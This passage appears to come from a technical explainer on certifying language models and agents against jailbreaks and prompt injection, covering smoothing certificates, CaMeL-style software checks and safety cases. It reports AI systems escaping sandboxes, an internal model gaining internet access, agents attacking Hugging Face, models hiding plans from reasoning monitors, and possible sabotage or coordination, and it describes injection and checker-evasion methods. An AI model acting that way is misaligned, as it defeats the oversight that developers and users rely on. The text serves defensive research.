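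Erase-and-check needs far more checks if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. To protect a 100-token prompt against up to five scattered insertions, it has to examine about 79 million versions of the prompt. More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each version, the system would reject about 2% of safe prompts after 21 checks and practically all of them after 79 million.

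SmoothLLM, from the same year, makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on the model's responses. Its certificate, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out in full, assumes that a hostile suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that it stops working whenever at least k of its characters change. The probability that the attack fails on a given copy is then at least the probability that k or more of the random changes land in the suffix. But a defender cannot check whether suffixes nobody has seen are k-unstable.

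Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters. Attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but their success rate did not drop to zero at any particular k. One curve fitted to the Llama 2 results levels off at 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra propose the weaker assumption that a suffix with at least k changed characters still works with probability at most ε. In their example, with k = 6 and ε = 5%, ten copies are enough to certify a defence rate of 95%.

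The weaker assumption is more believable, but the 5% comes from suffixes produced by existing attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. An attacker could search for a suffix that survives character changes more often, and the certificate would not apply to it. The keep-k bound avoids this problem because it allows for the worst possible replacement.

### How large are certificates in practice?

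*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied smoothing to safety detectors, which were language models instructed to label a request safe or unsafe. One method masks each token in a copy of the request independently with probability β. If an attacker changes d tokens, all d are masked with probability βᵈ, so the detection rate falls by at most 1 − βᵈ. Another method replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary and has a similar but more complicated bound.

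With random replacement, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certificate of 2.02 changed tokens on 50 harmful requests. Chen and colleagues also simulated suffix attacks on a Llama-3-8B detector by fixing the first ten tokens of each request and adding padding at the end. The average certificate was 6.41 changed tokens, which could be anywhere after the first ten. The certificate covers replacements in a padded prompt of fixed length, so it does not mean the detector can withstand every six-token suffix.

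Both figures depend on a very low threshold for calling a prompt harmful. In the first test, β was 0.1, so each copy kept about 90% of the tokens. With masking, a copy would hide two changed tokens only 1% of the time. Even if the detector flagged every copy of the original request, the bound would guarantee a detection rate of only 1% after two changes. Chen and colleagues therefore treated a prompt as harmful if the detector would flag more than 0.0046% of its copies, or about one in 22,000. When they recalculated six of their token-level results with a 10% threshold, the average certificate was zero.

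The low threshold is reasonable if harmless prompts almost never trigger the detector. Chen and colleagues saw no false alarms in 100,000 copies of each harmless prompt they used to set the threshold, but they did not check it on other prompts. A threshold this low would also mean that using the detector takes a lot of computation. If the detector flags one copy in 22,000, a system needs about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one flag. Certification took a million copies per prompt, and all the experiments together ran for about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) also considers the usual tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input impractical for large models that process images and text.

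For short requests, a much larger certificate would be undesirable. Replacing one word turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake", so a detector with a certificate for that change would have to flag the cake request too. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens could change in each of the 50 requests before the harmful meaning might disappear. The average was 2.12, only slightly above the GPT-4o detector's certificate. Certificates for longer requests have more room to improve. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, their estimate rose to 14.6 tokens, but the Llama-3-8B detector's certificate reached only about 4 to 7, depending on the settings.

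Chen and colleagues also ran attacks that show why certificates are useful for randomised defences. Their strongest attack, which had full access to the model and the defence, almost always defeated defences without randomness, but models protected by token masking still refused at least 80% of the time. They consider that figure misleading, because the randomness makes it hard to identify which changes help the attack. They found that adding "do not answer this question" to a request for bomb-making instructions led the masked detector to label it safe.

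### Two smoothing methods from 2026

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply the keep-k method to a chatbot. Their method, *Certified Semantic Smoothing*, leaves the system prompt and chat formatting intact and hides a random share of the user's tokens from the model. Let p_A be the share of copies the model refuses, p_B the share with which it complies, and ρ the probability that a copy contains no replaced token. Their proof shows that refusals remain in the majority if

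$$p_A - p_B > 2(1 - \rho)$$

This agrees with the bound derived above. But the paper's theorem and the algorithm that calculates the certificates have 1 − 2ρ on the right-hand side, which is 1 less than in that bound. Their condition guarantees only that the refusal rate stays above zero, not above one half. In the 100-token example, it would certify 24 replaced tokens instead of five.

The paper reports an average certificate of 14.6 tokens when each copy keeps 70% of the user's text, but this does not follow from the proof. At that setting, a copy leaves out a replaced token only 30% of the time. Even if the model refused every copy of the original, it might refuse only 30% of the copies after one replacement, so the correct bound certifies no replacements. If each copy kept 30% of the text, the bound could certify one. The mistaken condition doesn't explain the 14.6 either, because it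 could certify at most seven tokens with the paper's 100,000 samples.

The attack results do not depend on the theorem. On Llama-3-8B, when each copy kept 70% of the text, the success rate of a gradient search for suffixes fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The success rate of TAP, which builds a tree of rewritten prompts, fell from 68.9% to 0.8%. The average response time rose from 0.85 to 1.95 seconds, presumably with far fewer copies than certification required. These improvements are large, but the figures may be unreliable. SmoothLLM's certified accuracy, for example, is 4.2% in the text but 62.1% in the results table.

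Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to make the altered copies easier for the model to understand. Their method, described in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, randomly changes characters and words, then cleans up each copy by correcting its spelling or by paraphrasing, translating or summarising it. The model responds to the cleaned copies. If more than half of the responses comply, the system answers the original question, and otherwise it refuses.

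Their theorem concerns only the vote. If the model refuses each altered copy of an attack prompt with probability α, the system refuses that prompt with probability at least 1 − ε as long as

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}}$$

In the standard setting of ten copies, the theorem guarantees 99% refusal only if α is at least 98%. With two copies, α would have to exceed 100%, so the theorem cannot guarantee 99% refusal.

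The theorem does not show that α is high for an attack nobody has tried. Lin and colleagues relate α to the strength of the disruption by assuming that refusal increases by at least L for each unit of disruption. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a quantity can change and doesn't guarantee any increase. The keep-k bound provides the missing step for its own kind of copy by limiting how far the refusal rate can fall between the original prompt and the attacked one.

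Measured attack success rates are lower with the defence, but some are still substantial. In PAIR, one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past another. PAIR attacked the defended system directly, while AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies, produced its prompts against the undefended model.

| Model | PAIR, no defence | Adaptive PAIR, with defence | AutoDAN-Turbo, no defence | AutoDAN-Turbo, with defence |
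|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 22% | 80% | 38% |
| Llama 2 | 12% | 2% | 31% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 12% | 60% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 16% | 64% | 31% |

The defence had little effect on usefulness. Vicuna's score on an instruction-following test fell from 38.1% to 36.7%. Running ten copies took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for one.

### How can training widen a certificate?

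Training can increase p(x), the refusal rate on altered copies, and a higher p(x) gives a larger certificate under the keep-k bound. In the 100-token example, refusal rates of 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% on the copies give certificates covering two, three, four and five replaced tokens respectively. Developers can measure the finished model's refusal rate by sampling, so they don't have to trust the training process to use these figures.

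Cheng and colleagues train for this purpose by hiding a random share of the tokens in each request and teaching the model to give the correct safety verdict from the rest. Adversarial training could also help if it made the model better at recognising incomplete harmful requests. But making known attacks on complete prompts succeed less often wouldn't necessarily improve the certificate, because the model has to refuse random fragments, which may look nothing like the prompts those attacks produce.

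Training alone can improve the certificate only up to a point. Even if the model refused every ten-token copy, seven replaced tokens could reduce the bound to 46.7%, so the certificate cannot cover more than six replacements at that length. Keeping fewer tokens in each copy raises the limit. With five-token copies and a refusal rate of 95%, the certificate would cover 11 replacements, but recognising a harmful request from five of its 100 tokens is much harder.

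Training also has to include fragments of harmless requests, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse every fragment. Kumar and colleagues did this for erase-and-check, adding shortened versions of safe prompts to their classifier's training data. But fragments of harmful and harmless requests can be identical, and no amount of training can teach a model to tell those apart.

Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test fell from 68.3% when the model saw 90% of the tokens to 34.2% when it saw 10%, with random guessing at 25%. This drop matters less if the system uses the partial copies only to decide whether to refuse, but it still suggests that models have trouble understanding the very sparse copies that allow the largest certificates.

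### Which attacks fall outside a certificate?

A paraphrase or translation usually changes far more than five tokens, so the certificate doesn't cover it. It may not cover small insertions either, because adding one word at the start of a prompt shifts every later token by one position, which may count as dozens of replacements under the keep-k bound. Erase-and-check covers added tokens but not rewording.

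Lin and colleagues found that erase-and-check stopped every gradient-search suffix on Vicuna, but adaptive PAIR still succeeded 12% of the time and AutoDAN-Turbo 37%. These results don't contradict the certificate, because both attacks can rewrite the whole request. The defence also cut Vicuna's score on following instructions from 38.1% to 19.3%, so even a large loss of usefulness didn't protect against rewording.

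Each certificate also covers only the prompts near one starting prompt. The 10³⁰ prompts in the example are a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁴⁵⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and certifying a million harmful requests would still leave almost all of these possible prompts uncovered. Most of them are gibberish, but a new harmful request, or a familiar one in new words, can easily be more than five replacements away from every certified prompt. A developer who certifies many prompts also needs higher confidence in each result to be confident in all of them together, as when testing a list of prompts.

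These limits are especially restrictive for agents, because an attacker can fill an email the agent will read with hundreds of tokens of instructions. A certificate that starts from a harmless inbox and covers five changed tokens does not cover an injected paragraph. If it started from an inbox that already contained an injection, it would cover only small changes to that injection.

Mistakes in recognising refusals can also make a certificate too large. Suppose an automated judge records refusals for 95% of the altered copies, but 5% of all the copies received harmful answers that it mistook for refusals. The true refusal rate is then 90%, and the certificate should cover four replaced tokens instead of five. Similarly, a certificate for a safety detector shows only that the detector will keep flagging altered versions of a request it already flags. It doesn't cover requests that the detector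 misses in their original form.

### Can a program verify the network itself?

Smoothing treats the model as a black box, so its certificate must hold even for the worst model that would produce the observed refusal rate. Chen and colleagues prove that, for their smoothing methods, no stronger guarantee can be derived from this rate alone. A larger certificate would need more information about the model, which a program could in principle get from the weights.

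Exact verification checks every way the network could behave on a set of inputs. In a network of ReLUs, each unit either passes its input through or outputs zero. For any one combination of these states, the network is linear and easy to check. But 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Good algorithms can rule out many at once, but the worst cases still take too much computation to verify.

*Interval bound propagation* is faster but less precise. It starts with the lowest and highest possible value of each input and calculates a range for every later value in the network. If the final range contains only safe outputs, the property holds for every input in the set. The method loses precision because the ranges don't record how values depend on each other. If x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives −1 to 1. A transformer, the network behind most language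 models, repeatedly multiplies and combines values that come from the same tokens, so these errors can build up over dozens of layers until the final range includes both refusal and compliance.

Chen and colleagues use smoothing because, they say, exact worst-case verification remains difficult to scale to modern architectures. *BEAVER* avoids this problem by running a language model on a single prompt and exploring its possible replies to calculate bounds on its responses. Extending the result to the 10³⁰ prompts within five replacements would require repeating the calculation for each prompt or finding a way to do it for all of them at once.

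## What evidence could support a bound for a deployed agent?

A deployed agent includes a model, tools, accounts, permissions and the software that carries out the model's tool calls. A developer can support some claims about this whole system that nobody could support for the model alone. These claims concern how often the forbidden act happens, and the act counts as prevented whether the model refused it or something else stopped it.

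### What must the claim state?

"Our email agent leaks files less than 1% of the time" is too vague to check. A fuller claim might be that, for the next 30 days, version 4.2 of the agent, with its current tools and settings, has at most a 1% chance of sending a customer's files to an address the customer hasn't approved, even if an attacker sends that customer up to 1,000 emails containing any text. The company would add that it has 95% confidence in the figure. This version gives the forbidden event, the permitted inputs, the number of attempts, the period, the model version and the confidence level. Changing any of them changes the claim:

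| Change | Effect on the 1% bound |
|---|---|
| The forbidden event becomes revealing anything in the files | The bound no longer applies, because the agent could copy a file's contents into a calendar invitation |
| Emails may also contain images | There is no bound for emails with images |
| The attacker may send 10,000 emails | The bound rises to 10%, provided the 1% limit holds for each batch of 1,000 whatever happened in earlier batches |
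| The period becomes a year | The bound covers the other 11 months only if the evidence for it doesn't go out of date |
| The company releases version 4.3 | There is no bound for the new version until the company has evidence about it |
| The company wants 99.9% confidence | The same evidence supports only a looser bound (6.9/n instead of 3/n for n clean random tests) |

A worst-case bound still holds if the inputs are narrowed, say to emails in French, but a bound on the average failure rate may not, because the agent can fail much more often on a small group of inputs than it does on average.

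Model updates are a particular problem because small changes in the failure rate add up over many attempts. Suppose a developer knew that an update changed the probability of failure by at most 0.1 percentage points on every input. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the attacker's overall chance of success could rise from 1% to about 64%, so the developer could no longer rely on the old bound. New tools, a new system prompt or a change to a connected service can also invalidate the bound, even if the model's weights stay the same.

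### Forbidding an action in software

A language model only produces text. Separate software reads the tool calls in that text and carries them out, so the software can also decline to. In the email agent, a few lines of code could compare each recipient with a list of approved addresses and discard any message to someone else. If F is the set of forbidden calls and the software never executes a call in F, then

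$$P(\text{agent executes a call in } F \mid x) = 0 \quad \text{for every input } x$$

This is the kind of universal guarantee that Moon and Varshney look for outside the model. It holds even if the model's own minimum refusal rate is zero, and proving it requires examining a short program instead of billions of weights.

The proof assumes that the code is correct, that the agent cannot edit the list, and that every route to the outside world passes through the check. The last assumption is hard to ensure in a large system. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access. Outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research later found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

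*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the nested barriers OpenAI now uses: sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to get out. OpenAI also monitors the models' behaviour, because it concluded from its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

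### CaMeL and the meeting notes

A fixed list of addresses is too restrictive for many useful tasks. For example, a user might ask an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes, so the agent has to use the notes to choose the recipient, but someone may have planted instructions in them.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) designed CaMeL for this problem in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. The first model sees the user's request but never the notes. It writes a program, which in simplified form might be:

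```
notes = find_file("notes from last meeting")
address = ask_reader(notes, "Bob's email address")
title = ask_reader(notes, "the document Bob asked for")
document = find_file(title)
send_email(address, document)
```

The interpreter then handles the task as follows:

1. It fetches the notes and passes them to the second model, the reader, which has no tools.
2. The reader finds the address and the title and returns them to the interpreter.
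3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may see it. The address, for example, came from notes that other people could edit.
4. Before it sends the email, it checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might allow a document to go only to people who already have access to it, or to an address the user typed.
5. If the policy allows the email, the interpreter sends it. Otherwise it blocks the email or asks the user.

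Suppose the notes contain an order to forward the entire inbox to a stranger. The reader model might accept the order, but it can't forward anything, and the program has no line that forwards the inbox. An attacker could instead replace Bob's address in the notes with their own. The program would then run as written and try to send the document to the attacker. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, but the policy does, because the attacker's address isn't authorized to receive the document.

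CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with this kind of protection, while an undefended system completed 84%. That is a modest loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on either model resisting attacks. The design works less well when the plan depends on something the agent hasn't read yet, such as when a user asks the agent to carry out the steps listed in an email.

An agent that operates a computer has this trouble constantly, because it normally looks at the screen before choosing each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planning model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. On a benchmark of computer tasks, this kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It also allows a new attack, in which someone alters the screen so that the agent takes a planned branch that is wrong for the situation.

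Other systems focus on the policy. Progent lets the policy change in response to the user's prompts, while Conseca has a separate model write a policy for each task. Both are more flexible than a fixed set of rules, but if a model writes a bad policy, the protection can fail even when the software enforces that policy perfectly.

### Security as a game

Cryptographers define security through a game between an attacker and a system, and the same approach works for agents. The definition first fixes the attacker's powers, such as seeing the model's weights, choosing the documents the agent reads or tampering with its training data, and sets a limit on computation. The agent then receives a task along with whatever the attacker supplied, and produces an action or a program y. The attacker wins if y breaks a written rule φ. The agent is secure to level ε if

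$$\max_{\text{attackers}}\ P(y \text{ breaks } \varphi) \le \varepsilon$$

where the maximum covers every attacker with those powers. This is a floor of 1 − ε for the whole system. A second game, without an attacker, measures whether the agent does what users want, so that an agent can't pass by refusing everything.

In cryptography, a proof of security typically shows that anyone who could win the game could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible. Nobody has found such a problem behind a language model's refusals. But cryptographers also prove that a system is secure by relying on the security of one of its parts, and this works for an agent in which one model writes a program, a checker compares the program with the rule, and software runs only what the checker approves. A forbidden program can then run only if the checker approves it, so

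$$P(\text{forbidden program runs}) \le P(\text{checker approves a forbidden program})$$

This would still hold even if an attacker fully controlled the model that writes the programs. That model does affect usefulness, because the checker rejects any program it can't analyse, and the user then gets nothing.

### What software checks miss

All of these guarantees cover only compliance with the written rule, which may be wrong. For example, a policy that lets the agent send documents to anyone with a company address also lets it send them to a contractor who has one. Asking the user to approve doubtful cases helps, but people who see many requests tend to start approving them without reading them.

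An attacker can also misuse permitted actions. Suppose an agent may pay known suppliers up to £500 per invoice. Someone who has taken over a supplier's email account could send 40 false invoices for £500 each and collect £20,000 without any payment breaking the rule. The developer could also limit the total paid, but would have to anticipate the need for that limit.

Checks on tool calls cannot prevent harm that lies in the text itself. If a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, there may be no tool call to block. CaMeL has a related gap, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. If a planted instruction makes the model reading an email summarise it falsely, the program still runs correctly and the user gets a false summary. Preventing this requires checking what the text means, usually with another language model, which sometimes makes mistakes.

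### Combining two imperfect safeguards

Suppose an agent's model proposes a forbidden act in at most 1% of cases, and a checker would miss a forbidden act in at most 1% of all cases. If the two kinds of error are independent, multiplying these figures gives a failure rate of at most 0.01%. In the worst case, the model would propose the act in 100 of 10,000 cases, and the checker would miss about one of those proposals.

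The checker might miss the act in the same 100 cases in which the model proposes it. Both error rates would still be 1%, but the act would go ahead 100 times. Without an assumption about how the errors are related, the joint rate can be anything up to the smaller of the two rates, so a developer can claim only that it is at most 1%.

Even a weak relationship has a large effect. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.1, the joint rate is

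$$0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.0011$$

or about 11 failures in 10,000 cases, eleven times as many as with independent errors.

The safer calculation uses the checker's miss rate on the forbidden acts that the model actually proposes:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model proposes the act}) \times P(\text{checker misses it} \mid \text{model proposes it})$$

If the second figure is at most 1%, the joint rate is at most 0.01%, with no assumption of independence. The second figure takes more work to measure, because by the 3/n rule the tester needs about 300 forbidden proposals with no misses. At one proposal per 100 cases, the tester must run about 30,000 cases. Writing the 300 proposals by hand would be quicker, but a model under attack may disguise the act in ways the tester wouldn't think of. Either bound could also be wrong, so two bounds at 95% confidence guarantee only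 90% confidence in their product.

If both limits are averages, the joint rate is also an average. The product would give a true minimum only if both limits held on every input.

A checker that is also a language model is likely to share some of the agent's weaknesses. If both models had similar training data, a request in a rarely used language may get past both. If they have the same weights, a trick that works on one will probably work on the other. The checker may also read the same malicious email as the agent, and the email can include a sentence telling any checker that the user has already approved a transfer. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning works best if the agent writes its intentions there. OpenAI describes a model as harder to monitor when it leaves its plan to cheat out of its reasoning.

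Developers can reduce the overlap by using safeguards that fail for different reasons. Code that compares two addresses doesn't interpret language, so persuasive wording can't affect it. A checker that receives only the user's request and the proposed action, not the email, is harder to influence than one that receives everything. These choices make independence more plausible, but developers still have to measure how often the safeguards fail together.

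### Safety cases

A claim about a deployed agent therefore depends on several kinds of evidence, including proofs about software, test results and judgements about harm. A *safety case* combines this evidence in one argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a report that uses a structured argument and evidence to show that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a similar definition, also tied to a given context. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases.

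A safety case divides a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. It also lists *defeaters*, possible facts that would undermine the evidence, and explains what has been done about each. For the email agent, one defeater would be a route to the internet that bypasses the recipient check.

The AI Security Institute's debate sketch is a detailed example. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company using an agent to do research in an offline data centre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and returns a paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The danger they examine most closely is sabotage, such as faked experimental data. Their four main claims need different kinds of support:

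| Claim | Support from theory | Support from tests or expert analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play | A proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play this well | Signs that further training brings little improvement, and that the model isn't avoiding winning strategies |
| Debaters at their best are mostly honest | A proof that a debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | Trial debates that compare human judgements with known answers |
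| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training gives the agent the same incentives as before | Checks that the updates work properly and happen often enough |
| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | A calculation of how many bad actions the error rate allows | Expert analysis of how many bad actions successful sabotage would take |

The theory supplies what the institute calls an asymptotic guarantee, but several of the other entries are still only hoped for. A model could avoid certain winning arguments during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, and Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. The second claim also assumes that small errors in a debate don't change its outcome, and they list no evidence for this. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts, because judges may share biases that no amount of debate corrects.

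The fourth claim has the same problem as the two safeguards. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But an agent that takes exactly ten bad actions in every tenth run, and none in the others, has the same average rate and could sabotage 10% of its papers. Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining bad action does as much harm as possible, and they want runs isolated from each other so that bad actions can't accumulate. They still list coordination as a defeater, because copies of the same model might act together without communicating.

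They also propose checking each finished paper with several debates and using it only if it passes all of them. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing one debate, its chance of passing five independent debates is one in 100,000. But if the debates share a bias that lets any false paper that passes one pass them all, the chance remains 10%.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes use

The sketch applies only to *low-stakes* settings, where a few bad decisions cannot do much damage. The product ρk has to be small compared with what is at stake, where ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is the number of decisions between training updates. For an agent whose worst decision costs £200 and which is updated every 50 decisions, ρk is £10,000, which a company might accept.

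In a *high-stakes* setting, one decision can be disastrous. If an agent wrongly transfers £5 million, training it on the mistake afterwards won't bring the money back. Buhl and colleagues say that their third and fourth claims both fail in this setting. One of their suggestions is to have the agent generate many candidate actions and apply the checks before it carries any of them out, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

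Software limits can move an agent from the second kind of setting to the first. If the payment system rejects anything above £200, the largest possible payment falls from £5 million to £200, however the model behaves. The developer can then tolerate a higher failure rate. No similar limit exists for an agent whose most harmful output is information, since nobody can take the information back or cap how far it spreads.

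### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, during its training pause, OpenAI proposed that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

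The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For instance, developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if this passed a set threshold. They would also keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the proposed review. A colleague looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The team also needs a plan to pause every affected run if someone finds a flaw, such as a new security hole, that could invalidate the case.

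OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning three days after publishing the proposal, and by November it said it had introduced safety cases. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't by themselves support a claim about a deployed agent. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, says the full list is a good goal but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. A safety case shares that weakness with a software policy, since neither covers dangers its writers didn't think of.

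Outside checks could help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first independent assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not produce subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
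- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

The second claim is about the attacks somebody tried, and the third is about past use. Neither would bound what happens with a new attack, but both would be stronger evidence from an outside team than from OpenAI. Apollo plans to publish its limitations and any questions it couldn't assess. thezvi thinks the choice of assessors is good but says the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

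InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since suggested extending the principle beyond its own training runs by requiring every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to cross a set capability threshold. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this requirement.

### Adversarial training as one premise

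In a safety case for the email agent, a proof about the software could support the claim that files never go to unapproved addresses. Adversarial training would be more useful for harms that software can't define, such as false summaries and dangerous instructions. The claim for these would be that the trained model produces them in at most a stated share of cases under a stated kind of attack. Training makes that claim more likely to be true, but the evidence has to come from testing the finished model, preferably with new attacks from people who know how the defence works.

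A lower failure rate also makes the other safeguards easier to use. If the model proposes forbidden acts in 0.1% of cases instead of 1%, a team reviewing the checker's output has a tenth as many real alerts to investigate, and users see fewer requests for approval.

But the training can also change how well the checker works. Suppose the model loses reward in training whenever the checker catches a forbidden act. The model may learn to avoid forbidden acts, or to propose them in forms the checker misses. If its rate of forbidden proposals falls from 1% to 0.1% while the checker's miss rate on those proposals rises from 1% to 20%, the joint rate doubles from 0.01% to 0.02%. Under OpenAI's guidelines, automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning because of a similar risk. A model that loses reward for what it writes there could learn to hide its intentions from the monitors.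 A developer who repeats adversarial training would therefore have to remeasure the checker's miss rate each time, using forbidden acts proposed by the newly trained model.
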